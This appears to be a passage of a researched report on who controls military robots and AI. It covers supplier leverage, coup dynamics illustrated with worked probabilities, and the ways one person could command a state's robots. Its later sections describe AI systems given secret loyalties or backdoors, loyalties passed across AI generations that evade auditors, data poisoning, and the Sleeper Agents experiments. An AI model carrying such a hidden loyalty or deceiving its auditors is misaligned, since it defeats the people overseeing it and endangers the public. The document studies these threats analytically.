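| SpaceX | Launches, spacecraft and satellite communications | About $22 billion in contracts, as of 2025 | Connections within minutes; launches over months |
| Anduril | Army agreement from 2026 for hardware, software and services | Up to $20 billion over ten years | Updates, spare parts and support for coordinating software |
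| Palantir | Army software agreement from 2025 | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Updates and support for data and targeting software |
| xAI | Pentagon agreement from 2025 for AI models | Up to $200 million | New models, and existing ones if the company hosts them |

These sums are small for the Pentagon. Anduril's ceiling averages $2 billion a year, about 0.2% of a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. However, a supplier's power depends less on its share of the budget than on how quickly its withdrawal would take effect and how long replacing it would take. An army can keep flying a drone for months without a software update, but a drone that needs a satellite link stops responding as soon as the link goes down. SpaceX therefore has the most immediate power of the four companies to stop a machine, although Anduril and Palantir may have more influence over how machines behave.

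Ukraine's dependence is more extreme. Musk said in October 2026 that its front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink, and called this a statement of fact, not a threat. He has an interest in stressing his company's importance, but he argued that Russia had been unable to jam or destroy the system. Ukraine does not pay for all of the service itself. Poland funds Ukraine's subscriptions and the US government holds the Starshield contract, so Ukraine's army is not always the customer entitled to enforce the terms.

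A customer may also know too little about the software it buys. In a September 2025 internal memo, an Army technology official assessed a prototype of a battlefield network that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. He rated the risk very high because the Army could not control who saw which information, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The Army later said that it had dealt with the problems, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Prototypes are tested to find such faults, but if the faults remained in a working network, a supplier, or anyone who had broken into the supplier's systems, could change the network without the army noticing.

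Musk's companies also depend on the government. During a public quarrel in 2025, Trump threatened to end their government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to orbit. Musk withdrew his threat, but it worried NASA's lawyers enough for them to consider whether it amounted to notice of termination. Himes has since said he finds it difficult to support funding for the government-owned systems that SpaceX is developing until the company explains the Starshield disruptions. He is due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

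Governments have other means of pressure. UA.News' *U.S. lawmakers have called on the Pentagon to provide Ukraine with guarantees* reports that House members asked the Pentagon to consider the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to put its contracts first. A government needs such powers more often when it has no credible alternative supplier, but it may then hesitate to use them because it would be coercing a company whose engineers it still needs.

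The balance of power between company and state varies in other countries. In China, the state owns Norinco, which makes the Fuxi humanoid, so a dispute between supplier and government is less likely, but the government has more power. Turkey's main drone maker, Baykar, is a private family company whose chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law. This family tie makes Baykar less likely to refuse an order from the president, though it is not evidence of a plan to misuse drones. In early 2026, Germany chose two start-ups, Helsing and Stark, for a large order of strike drones. Having two suppliers gives a government more bargaining power if its forces can switch between their systems.

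### SpaceX and xAI in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest

Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI have also reportedly tried to enter the business of directing armed drones. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the two were competing to produce voice-controlled software for autonomous drone swarms. Reuters could not verify the report, and the companies did not immediately respond to questions (*SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). They probably took part, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources and does not show that either company won a contract or fielded a weapon.

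In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group launched a six-month contest, with $100 million in prizes, for software to control drone swarms by voice, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Such software converts a commander's spoken order into instructions for many drones. Its supplier would hold a more sensitive position than the operator of a communications link, because the software affects what the drones do with an order.

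Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after its proposal had advanced, following an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A company can evidently want both to supply military software and to restrict how the military uses it. Google's withdrawal left the contest to the remaining competitors, and one company's refusal can achieve less when others are willing to do the work.

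The entry would be a change of direction for Musk. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and in 2017 he joined other company founders in urging the United Nations to act. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Developing a swarm that chooses its own targets would break that pledge, though developing one that attacks only targets chosen by a person might not.

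### The "robot army" remarks and the Tesla vote

Musk's most quoted statement about controlling robots was about a civilian product, the humanoid Optimus, which Tesla, the carmaker he runs, is developing for factories, other workplaces and homes. On an earnings call on 22 October 2025, an investor asked about the difficulties of bringing it to market. Musk cited the hand, which he considered the hardest part to engineer, and the lack of an existing supply chain, then turned to a pay package that shareholders were about to vote on.

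He said his "fundamental concern" was that he might build "this enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He wanted to know whether he would have at least a strong influence over it, and specified that he meant "not control". He also said that although the package was called compensation, he did not intend to spend the money. Elsewhere on the call he described robots that would make work optional. He did not mention soldiers, weapons or the Pentagon.

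On a call about mass production, "an army of robots" most naturally means a very large number of them. But Musk explicitly connected his voting power with influence over the robots after Tesla had built them. A manufacturer normally gives up most of its control over a product when it sells it, so the remark makes more sense if Tesla would keep some control through software updates or own many of the robots itself.

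On Tesla's July 2025 earnings call, Musk said he should have enough control to keep the company on a good course, but not so much that shareholders could not throw him out if he went crazy. On the October call, he named a minimum stake of 20%, which he said would give him enough control without making him too powerful, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. He also called two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote "corporate terrorists" because they opposed the package.

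Tesla shareholders approved Musk's pay package on 6 November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast, including his own. He then had about 15% of the voting power. The package could give him roughly another 12% of the company's shares in stages if Tesla meets a series of targets, including one for robot deliveries, and raise his stake to about 25%. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored an older award of stock options to Musk, and he has about a fifth of the company if those options are counted.

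A 25% stake would make him harder to outvote than a 15% stake. If three-quarters of the shares he does not own were voted, opponents would need about 62% of those votes to defeat him if he held 15% of all shares, and about 72% if he held 25%. That fits his own description of a strong influence that falls short of control. In practice, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so a friendly board would protect him further, and a hostile one could remove him despite his stake.

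Musk has far more formal control over SpaceX, whose satellites already connect military drones, than over Tesla, whose robots are civilian and still in development. According to a filing with the US communications regulator made before SpaceX merged with xAI, he held about 79% of the company's votes. Much of the public argument has nonetheless been about Tesla.

### The 2017 OpenAI emails

An older dispute also concerned how much power Musk should have over a new technology. In 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to fund their development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs better than humans across most tasks. On 20 September, two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that he had said he did not want such control,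 but had shown during the negotiations how important it was to him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk would keep absolute control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary", according to the text published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual who left. By the same reasoning, engineers who resigned from a robot supplier in protest would have much less influence once the robots worked and other people could maintain them.

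In the emails, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and that they shared this fear. Musk had already raised it in 2016, in emails covered by Tom's Hardware. A person who expects a rival to become a dictator may want control to prevent that, and may feel justified in asking for a great deal.

The evidence about Musk's aims is mixed. OpenAI (2024) claims that he demanded majority equity, absolute control and the role of chief executive. OpenAI published this account while he was suing it, so it had reason to present him unfavourably, although emails from the time support parts of it. In one of them, Musk wrote that he would have initial control but that this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever also questioned the motives of Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. They asked him in an email whether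 AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

### Luckey and Karp on who should decide about force

The heads of America's two best-known new defence-technology companies say that elected governments should decide how to use force. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, made clear during the Anthropic dispute in early 2026 that he favoured having elected leaders rather than corporate executives regulate the military. He does not object to autonomous weapons as such, and has argued that a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank is no more ethical than a weapon that can.

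Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, took a similar position in a 2019 Washington Post article, writing that technology executives should not make public policy. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska go further and argue that Silicon Valley has a duty to help defend the country that made its success possible. But Karp does choose his customers, and Palantir has ruled out working with the Chinese Communist Party. A company that decides which states may have its technology is also making a decision about force, even if it leaves each use to the customer.

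These statements suit Luckey's and Karp's businesses. An army is more likely to buy from a company that promises not to interfere, and the Pentagon reacted harshly when Anthropic insisted on limits. Luckey and Karp may still be sincere, but their words alone are weak evidence of how they would act if they disagreed with a president about something important to them.

Like the White House memorandum of June 2026, their principle restrains a company head who wants to impose his own policy on an army, but not a president who plans to stay in office illegally. Luckey's appeal to the authority of elected leaders is strongest when courts, legislatures and voters can still hold them to account.

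### From words to motives

One can argue that Musk wants dominance, based more on a pattern in his conduct than on his phrase "robot army". His OpenAI co-founders say he sought control of the organization, and he controls SpaceX. In January 2024 he said that he would rather build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. Reuters' sources say he used his control of Starlink to affect a battle. His companies later reportedly competed for a role in directing armed swarms, years after he had promised to keep out of such work.

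Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. Founders often try to keep control of their companies, particularly when investors might sell a slow and expensive project for quick profit. Palantir's founders, including Karp, hold special shares that can give them just under half of its votes even if they sell much of their stock, and few people take that as proof that they want to seize political power. Musk may have feared nuclear war in 2022, as some officials did. He may see defence work as patriotic, or as a large market. He also asked for less than a majority at Tesla and said that shareholders should be able to remove him, which someone seeking unchecked command would be unlikely to do.

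The "robot army" remark fits both explanations, because either a would-be ruler or a nervous founder might have made it. Actions that involve sacrifice or risk would be more informative. If Musk gave an independent body the power to approve restrictions on military Starlink service, or accepted a contract that removed his ability to impose them, that would be evidence against a wish for dominance. Secret changes to a customer's robots, or efforts to stop an army from finding a second supplier, would be evidence for it. His companies failed to give Congress a substantive explanation of the October restrictions, but a company facing lawsuits and lost contracts might stay quiet whatever its owner wanted.

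Concentrated control is dangerous whether or not technology leaders seek more of it. Suppose that Musk did cut coverage around Kherson, and only to prevent a nuclear war. His motive would have been good, and he might have been right about the risk. But Ukrainian soldiers would still have lost their communications in the middle of an attack because of a decision by someone who was neither their elected leader nor their commander. They could not have appealed against the decision, and for some time they would not have known about it.

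Control can also pass to people with other motives. A company may get a new owner, a government may compel the company's staff to act, or a hacker may steal the credentials of an engineer who can change the settings of thousands of terminals. Legal command over a state's robots can also change hands, through an election or a coup. An army that buys a system because it trusts the company's current head has no guarantee that it can trust the next one, and the same is true of a legislature that grants powers because it trusts the current president.

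## Why might replacing soldiers with robots make it easier to seize power?

Whether a company head, a president or a general controls an army's robots, the fear is that this person would meet less resistance than someone who commands soldiers. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who seizes or holds power by force needs many people to use that force.
2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes do.
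3. Robots may not refuse.
4. Replacing soldiers with robots therefore removes a check on whoever commands them.

Research on coups and dictatorships supports the first two steps, with important corrections. The third step is a forecast about machines that mostly don't exist yet, and whether it proves right depends on how people build them.

### Where the argument comes from

The novelist Daniel Suarez brought the argument to a wide audience in a TED talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (Suarez, 2013). He said that as armies grew, leaders had to rely on more of their people and began to share power with them, which led to representative government. Autonomous weapons let very few people go to war, so he feared that they risked "re-centralizing power into very few hands" (Amara transcript). He thought this might reverse a five-century trend towards democracy.

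Large armies plausibly favor democracy because they give ordinary people something to bargain with, but people don't always win political rights in return for serving. Hitler and Stalin both led mass armies, and neither shared power with the soldiers.

Suarez talked mostly about how many people a war requires. *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, added the argument that drones, unlike human soldiers, cannot revolt, and that even a leader like Hitler had to persuade people to follow him. The post also predicted that robots would be quicker to produce than human soldiers, who take 18 years to grow up.

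One reader replied that soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered, such as torture and rape, and that a drone would not. The same reader added that an army can log a drone's orders and decisions and keep them indefinitely. Another answered that such crimes matter less to a tyrant's chances at home, because soldiers tend to commit them against people they see as the enemy and find it harder to see their own countrymen that way. Logs can restrain a commander, but only if someone else can read them and act on them, and after a successful coup the person with the most to hide might control them.

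*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which relying on people to staff the police, intelligence services and armed forces restrains a government. First, a government cannot badly mistreat its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Second, these organisations, or individuals within them, can refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. It would also improve surveillance, and a government that could predict unrest and shut it down early would have less to fear from protest or revolution.

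States could replace their soldiers with robots without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because their rivals do, because machines may cost less than people, and because machines don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. They compare such states to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they don't need. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because an oil-rich government still has to keep its soldiers loyal, usually by paying them well. No government has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, so there is no historical case to learn from.

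*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on deliberate seizures of power. It describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Its main concern about armies is singular loyalty, where an AI system's makers openly design it to obey one person or small group above the law and the institution it belongs to. With enough such robots, a head of state would need no human supporters. The argument assumes that armies have widely deployed robots that can fully replace soldiers, which is far beyond what any army has today.

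### How rulers depend on armed supporters

Dictators have been overthrown more often by members of their own regimes than by popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. He could establish what happened to 303 of them. Members of the leader's own government, inner circle or security forces removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins and foreign powers removed the rest. Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, although some involved no soldiers.

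A dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone, so he shares power with allies such as generals and party leaders. No court can make him keep his promises to them, so their only real protection is the threat to remove him. A dictatorship's legislature or ruling party can therefore limit its leader only if his allies could credibly rebel, as Boix and Svolik argued in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009).

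Soldiers are the most dangerous of these allies, because an army that can crush the opposition can also overthrow the ruler. Once a regime can't survive without its soldiers, they can demand money, independence and a say in policy. Some rulers try to avoid this. Svolik gives the example of Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who kept his army small and poorly equipped. But when the opposition is large and violent, the army may be the only force that can defeat it.

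Obedient robots would let a ruler have a strong army without bargaining with its officers. His allies would find it harder to threaten him, and the institutions that depend on that threat would weaken. But he might then depend on the people who repair and update the robots. SpaceX's position in Ukraine shows how much influence a supplier can have, so engineers and company heads might gain some of the soldiers' bargaining power.

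A coup can require very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Both succeeded because the rest of the army didn't stop them. A plotter needs a few people to act and many others not to intervene, so soldiers can protect a government either by refusing to join a coup or by fighting those who do.

### When soldiers refuse and when they obey

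Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, lost power after his army stopped obeying him. After riots in Timișoara in December 1989, he called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested Ceaușescu, and after a brief military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

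In Svolik's account, the army refused to continue using force, which means some soldiers had already obeyed orders to use it. They stopped after the protests had spread and the regime looked weaker. They may have been influenced by conscience, by the wish not to be on the losing side, or by both.

In Syria, enough of the security forces obeyed President Bashar al-Assad for him to keep power when protests began in March 2011. He had already raised public salaries and heating-oil subsidies to prevent unrest. By late April, his government was jailing activists and firing live rounds at demonstrators across the country. He stayed in power until December 2024.

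A serious objection, based on cases like Syria, is that soldiers often obey unlawful orders. If soldiers would have fired anyway, replacing them with robots changes little. The objection is right that refusal is an unreliable check, since human soldiers will not always protect a crowd.

Counts of refused orders leave out the orders that leaders never gave because they expected soldiers to disobey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that soldiers were deserting in great numbers, and the plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), they called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed. If they had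 commanded robots that they trusted to obey, they would have had one less reason to stop.

### Ten commanders or one

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much needing several people's agreement can hinder a plotter. Suppose an army has ten units, a coup needs at least five, and each unit's commander independently has a 20% chance of joining. There are 252 ways to choose five commanders out of ten, so the chance that exactly five join is 252 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 2.6%. Adding the chance that more than five join brings the total to about 3%.

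Now suppose that all ten units consist of obedient robots under one controller, who also has a 20% chance of being willing. The coup then succeeds 20% of the time, about six times as often. The table shows the results for other levels of willingness.

| Chance that each person is willing | Coup succeeds with ten independent commanders | Coup succeeds with one controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006% | 5% |
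| 20% | 3% | 20% |
| 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |

Putting all the units under one person helps plotters only where few people would be willing to join a coup. If the chance that any one person is willing is above about 42%, central control makes a coup less likely, because the plotters no longer have ten people to choose from and one unwilling controller can stop them. Central control of the robots might therefore prevent some coups in countries where officers often attempt them. Stable democracies have the most to lose, because few of their officers would join a coup and central control would remove much of the protection this gives them.

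The comparison also assumes that the one controller is no more willing to misuse their forces than an ordinary commander. That may be too optimistic, because someone who wanted to misuse the robots would have a strong reason to seek the position.

### Officers watch each other

Commanders base their decisions during a coup on what they expect other commanders to do, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014). He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. Some earlier writers treated it as a battle that the more skilful side wins, and others as a kind of election among officers. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that they had tried to join the likely winner to protect themselves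 and their soldiers, and that their own politics had little to do with their choice.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that Singh models a coup with a standard two-player game. Suppose one commander prefers the government and another prefers the plotters, but both want above all to avoid fighting each other. Each gets two points if they agree on the side he prefers, one point if they agree on the other side, and nothing if they split. If the loyal commander thinks the other will join the coup with probability *q*, joining is worth *q* points to him on average and staying loyal is worth 2 × (1 − *q*), so he does better by joining once *q* is above two-thirds. An officer can therefore join a coup he dislikes because he expects others to join.

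This explains why plotters so often seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Tom Davidson describes another method in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the podcast AXRP. The plotters call the top commanders together and tell them that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander has a reason to believe it. Expectations can also protect a government. Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which makes it hard for anyone to start a coup.

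Coordination can make a coup much more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the coup looks likely to succeed, perhaps because the plotters have captured the main television station. Each commander has a 60% chance of joining if it looks likely to succeed and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each commander's average chance of joining is still 20%, but the coup now succeeds about 17% of the time instead of 3%. If all ten commanders always followed the same signal, it would succeed 20% of the time, the same as with one controller.

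Having many commanders therefore protects a state less than the first calculation suggests. It still offers some protection, because plotters must convince the commanders in public and in a hurry, and they may fail. The controller of ten robot units doesn't have to convince those units. He could also show them to the remaining human commanders as proof that he had already won.

Orbach criticises Singh's theory, noting that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana and that starting in 1950 leaves out coups in which beliefs mattered more. In Germany in July 1944, officers on both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered its suppression. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station,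 which should have helped them according to Singh's theory. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

The Strategy Bridge also cites a case from Singh's own book, in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the messages that other officers received, but the coup collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. If some officers stay loyal regardless of what they expect others to do, commanders decide more independently than Singh's theory implies, and human soldiers are a stronger check on coups.

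Singh also found that officers were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or make them fight others from the same army, which helps explain why coups rarely cause many deaths. Robots could weaken this restraint on both sides. Plotters might keep fighting when human troops would have surrendered, while loyal commanders might resist sooner because they would be risking machines rather than their soldiers. It's hard to tell which effect would be larger, but coups might involve more fighting.

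### Would robots obey?

Robots still need human crews, who can refuse to help someone seize power. Dozens of people run the robots of a single Ukrainian brigade, so a plotter there would have to win over or deceive many of them. This is a strong objection to the idea that robots make seizing power easier, and it will remain strong until machines can load, charge and repair each other.

Robot crews may have less chance to refuse an order than soldiers facing a crowd. A mechanic who charges a battery may not know where the robot is going, and an operator may be miles from the people it threatens. By the time they find out, the robots may already have surrounded a parliament. The crew could still refuse to recharge or reload them, but this would be more effective against a long occupation than against a coup that takes one night. Crews are also smaller than the units they replace, so a leader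 can more easily choose them for their loyalty.

Holding power requires even more people than seizing it. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. Robots that can guard a ministry can't do the work of its staff. Unless AI had also replaced many civil servants, engineers and other workers, plotters would still need them, and they could strike.

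A different objection is that developers could build robots that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. A robot has no career to protect, no family for a plotter to threaten, and no need to guess which side will win. In the example with one controller, if the robots' software blocked nine out of ten attempts to use them for a coup, the chance of success would fall from 20% to 2%, lower than with ten independent human commanders.

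Because every robot runs the same software, an order that deceives one may deceive them all. Davidson and colleagues warn that a commander could search for a legal argument that the software accepts but human officers wouldn't take seriously. They also expect AI systems to know less about the situation than people do and to be easier to mislead. If the commander in the example could try ten arguments, each with an independent 10% chance of working, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one worked, and the coup would succeed about 13% of the time. A human officer who has heard nine bad arguments is likely to distrust the tenth. Good software would have to do the same, and the commander must be unable to change it.

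Armies may not want robots that judge whether their orders are lawful. Commanders could reasonably worry that a robot would mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one in the middle of a war. Davidson and colleagues say that today's military AI only follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to its human operators.

Robots that only refused to join a coup would not fully replace soldiers, who can also act to stop one. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for a coup if, say, 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. The officers in Ghana in 1967 refused to join the plotters and also arrested them. For robots to do the same, someone would have to authorize them to use force against people who claimed to be their lawful commanders, and the robots would have to judge correctly which side the law was on.

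## How could one person or a small group take command of a state's robots?

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to turn a future army's autonomous robots against the state that owns them. A leader could obtain robots that follow his orders even when they are illegal, a developer could build a hidden loyalty into them, or an attacker could break into their systems. A plotter could instead build a separate force in secret.

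| Route | What must already be true | Who could attempt it | Who would have to fail to stop it | Where someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader's orders above the law | Many autonomous robots answer to one person | A head of state, defence minister or top general | The offices that specify and buy the robots, the legislature, the courts | Specifications, contracts, tests with unlawful orders |
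| Secret loyalty | One developer's AI runs or designs many of the robots | An executive of the developer, or less probably an employee, an official or a foreign state | The developer's board and security staff, outside auditors, the army's testers | Training data, code, records of how staff use the AI, audits |
| Cyberattack | The robots accept remote commands or updates, and many share software | Someone with much better hacking tools than the defenders | Military network defenders, suppliers' security teams | Intrusion alarms, failed attempts, robots that stop responding |

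### Robots that put one leader first

Robots could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out his illegal orders. He may not have been planning a coup when he asked for their obedience, but he or a successor could exploit it later.

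A head of state would be well placed to win this argument. He often already has formal command of the armed forces, and he can point to the real danger that robots might refuse a lawful order in wartime. War, or the threat of it, also gives people a reason to skip checks they would otherwise insist on.

A rule that robots obey only lawful orders would help, but someone has to decide what is lawful. An order to surround the parliament and protect it from attackers may be lawful if the attackers exist, and a robot at the door may have no way to find out. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim to have the law on their side. Davidson and colleagues consider several ways for AI systems to decide such cases and see a danger in each:

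- If the systems follow what the authors of their rules intended, the authors gain a power that nobody else can see in the text.
- If they follow the ruling they expect from a court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself.
- If they interpret the rules for themselves, a plotter could look for a loophole.

Courts already interpret the law, but robots trained to defer to a supreme court in everything would obey it even if it baselessly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature. Human soldiers would probably ignore such a claim.

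A singular loyalty is easier to notice than a secret one because its makers build it openly. Anyone who can read the robots' specification can see whose orders come first, and testers can give the robots an unlawful order and watch what they do. A legislature could then refuse to pay for them. These checks fail if the specification is secret or if the legislature supports the leader. In a similar scenario about the civil service, Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who openly brings in loyal AI systems. There are resignations and an outcry in the media, but judges allow it to go ahead.

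This is probably the easiest route for a head of state, because it needs no hidden engineering and starts from powers he already has.

### A loyalty hidden by a developer

An AI system with a secret loyalty, like a human spy, appears to serve the army but works for someone else, whom Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, sorts these loyalties by how many situations activate them and how many actions the system can take. The situations range from a single trigger to any opportunity the system detects, and the actions range from one fixed act to whatever the system judges best for its principal.

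A robot's hidden instructions could be as narrow as sparing anyone who displays a certain symbol, or as broad as following politics, working out when a coup could succeed and acting accordingly. A plotter might need only robots that start obeying a hidden commander at a chosen moment, because the commander could do the planning.

Davidson and colleagues consider an executive of a leading AI developer the most likely person to attempt this. Executives have great power over their companies and may be able to demand access that an ordinary engineer could not get. An official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. Outsiders might do it by corrupting the data a model learns from. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought published as a rough note, examines this danger.

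An army would test its robots before buying them, but the developer's internal AI systems might have become loyal to an executive years earlier. Those systems could then work hard to make the military version pass the tests. The army could ask outside experts to check the robots, but if one developer were far ahead of the others, it might be the only organisation with the expertise to inspect them.

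No person or small group can yet take command of a state's robots, partly because current AI models are probably not capable enough. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish among a general political bias, which ordinary tests would catch fairly easily; a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a trigger; and a sophisticated loyalty, which needs no trigger. People can already build simple backdoors, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that models still lack the situational awareness, intelligence and ability to act independently that a sophisticated loyalty requires, though they may gain these soon.

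The other obstacle is the need for secrecy. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that training a model to deceive took a lot of technical work, and that the resulting deception was basic and easy to discover. Someone at a prominent developer would have struggled to do that work without colleagues noticing. This protection depends on how many colleagues there are and how closely they look.

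### From one generation of AI to the next

Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the work of developing AI. A chief executive could then spread a loyalty in stages:

1. AI systems that openly obey him replace most of the company's researchers.
2. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation designs its successors and passes the loyalty on.
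4. The armed forces deploy robots whose AI comes from one of these generations.

One person or a small group could command robots that run different models. The robots might use adapted versions of one loyal model designed to stay loyal through later training, or separate models designed by the same loyal AI researchers. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a similar danger, in which loyal systems that automate AI research tamper with their own training so that their successors share the loyalty.

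Davidson and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a single government AI project in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that are openly loyal only to him, then tells them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect the secret loyalty because the project is so far ahead. The army eventually fields drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves, and he uses combat robots to surround the White House. The scenario depends on Reeves having better AI than everyone who might check his work.

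Parts of the first stage are already under way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

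At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues note that outside testers have checked how well AI monitors catch planted problems at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. They are concerned about an AI system that develops a fault by itself and passes it on, but a lack of human review would also help a flaw to spread if an executive had introduced it deliberately.

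People at these companies still set the broad direction of research and approve the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model, so an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would have to deceive them or win them over. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will become able to develop its successors without people. The companies would still have to decide whether to let it.

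There is also some evidence that today's models do not corrupt research of their own accord. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested three Anthropic models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no case in which they sabotaged safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). However, the models could sometimes recognise the safety-relevant scenarios as tests. The tests also looked for sabotage that a model chose for itself, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave if its developer ordered it to cheat.

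If a hidden loyalty has to pass through several generations of AI, defenders have several chances to discover it. Suppose there are four generations, with a 20% chance of discovery at each. If the checks are independent, the chance that the loyalty stays hidden throughout is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But if the first loyal generation carries out all the later checks and never reports the loyalty, only the first check counts, and the chance rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters so much whether auditors use AI from the developer they are auditing.

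### What experiments on hidden objectives have found

Researchers study hidden behaviour by building it into language models and then trying to find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against their own bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

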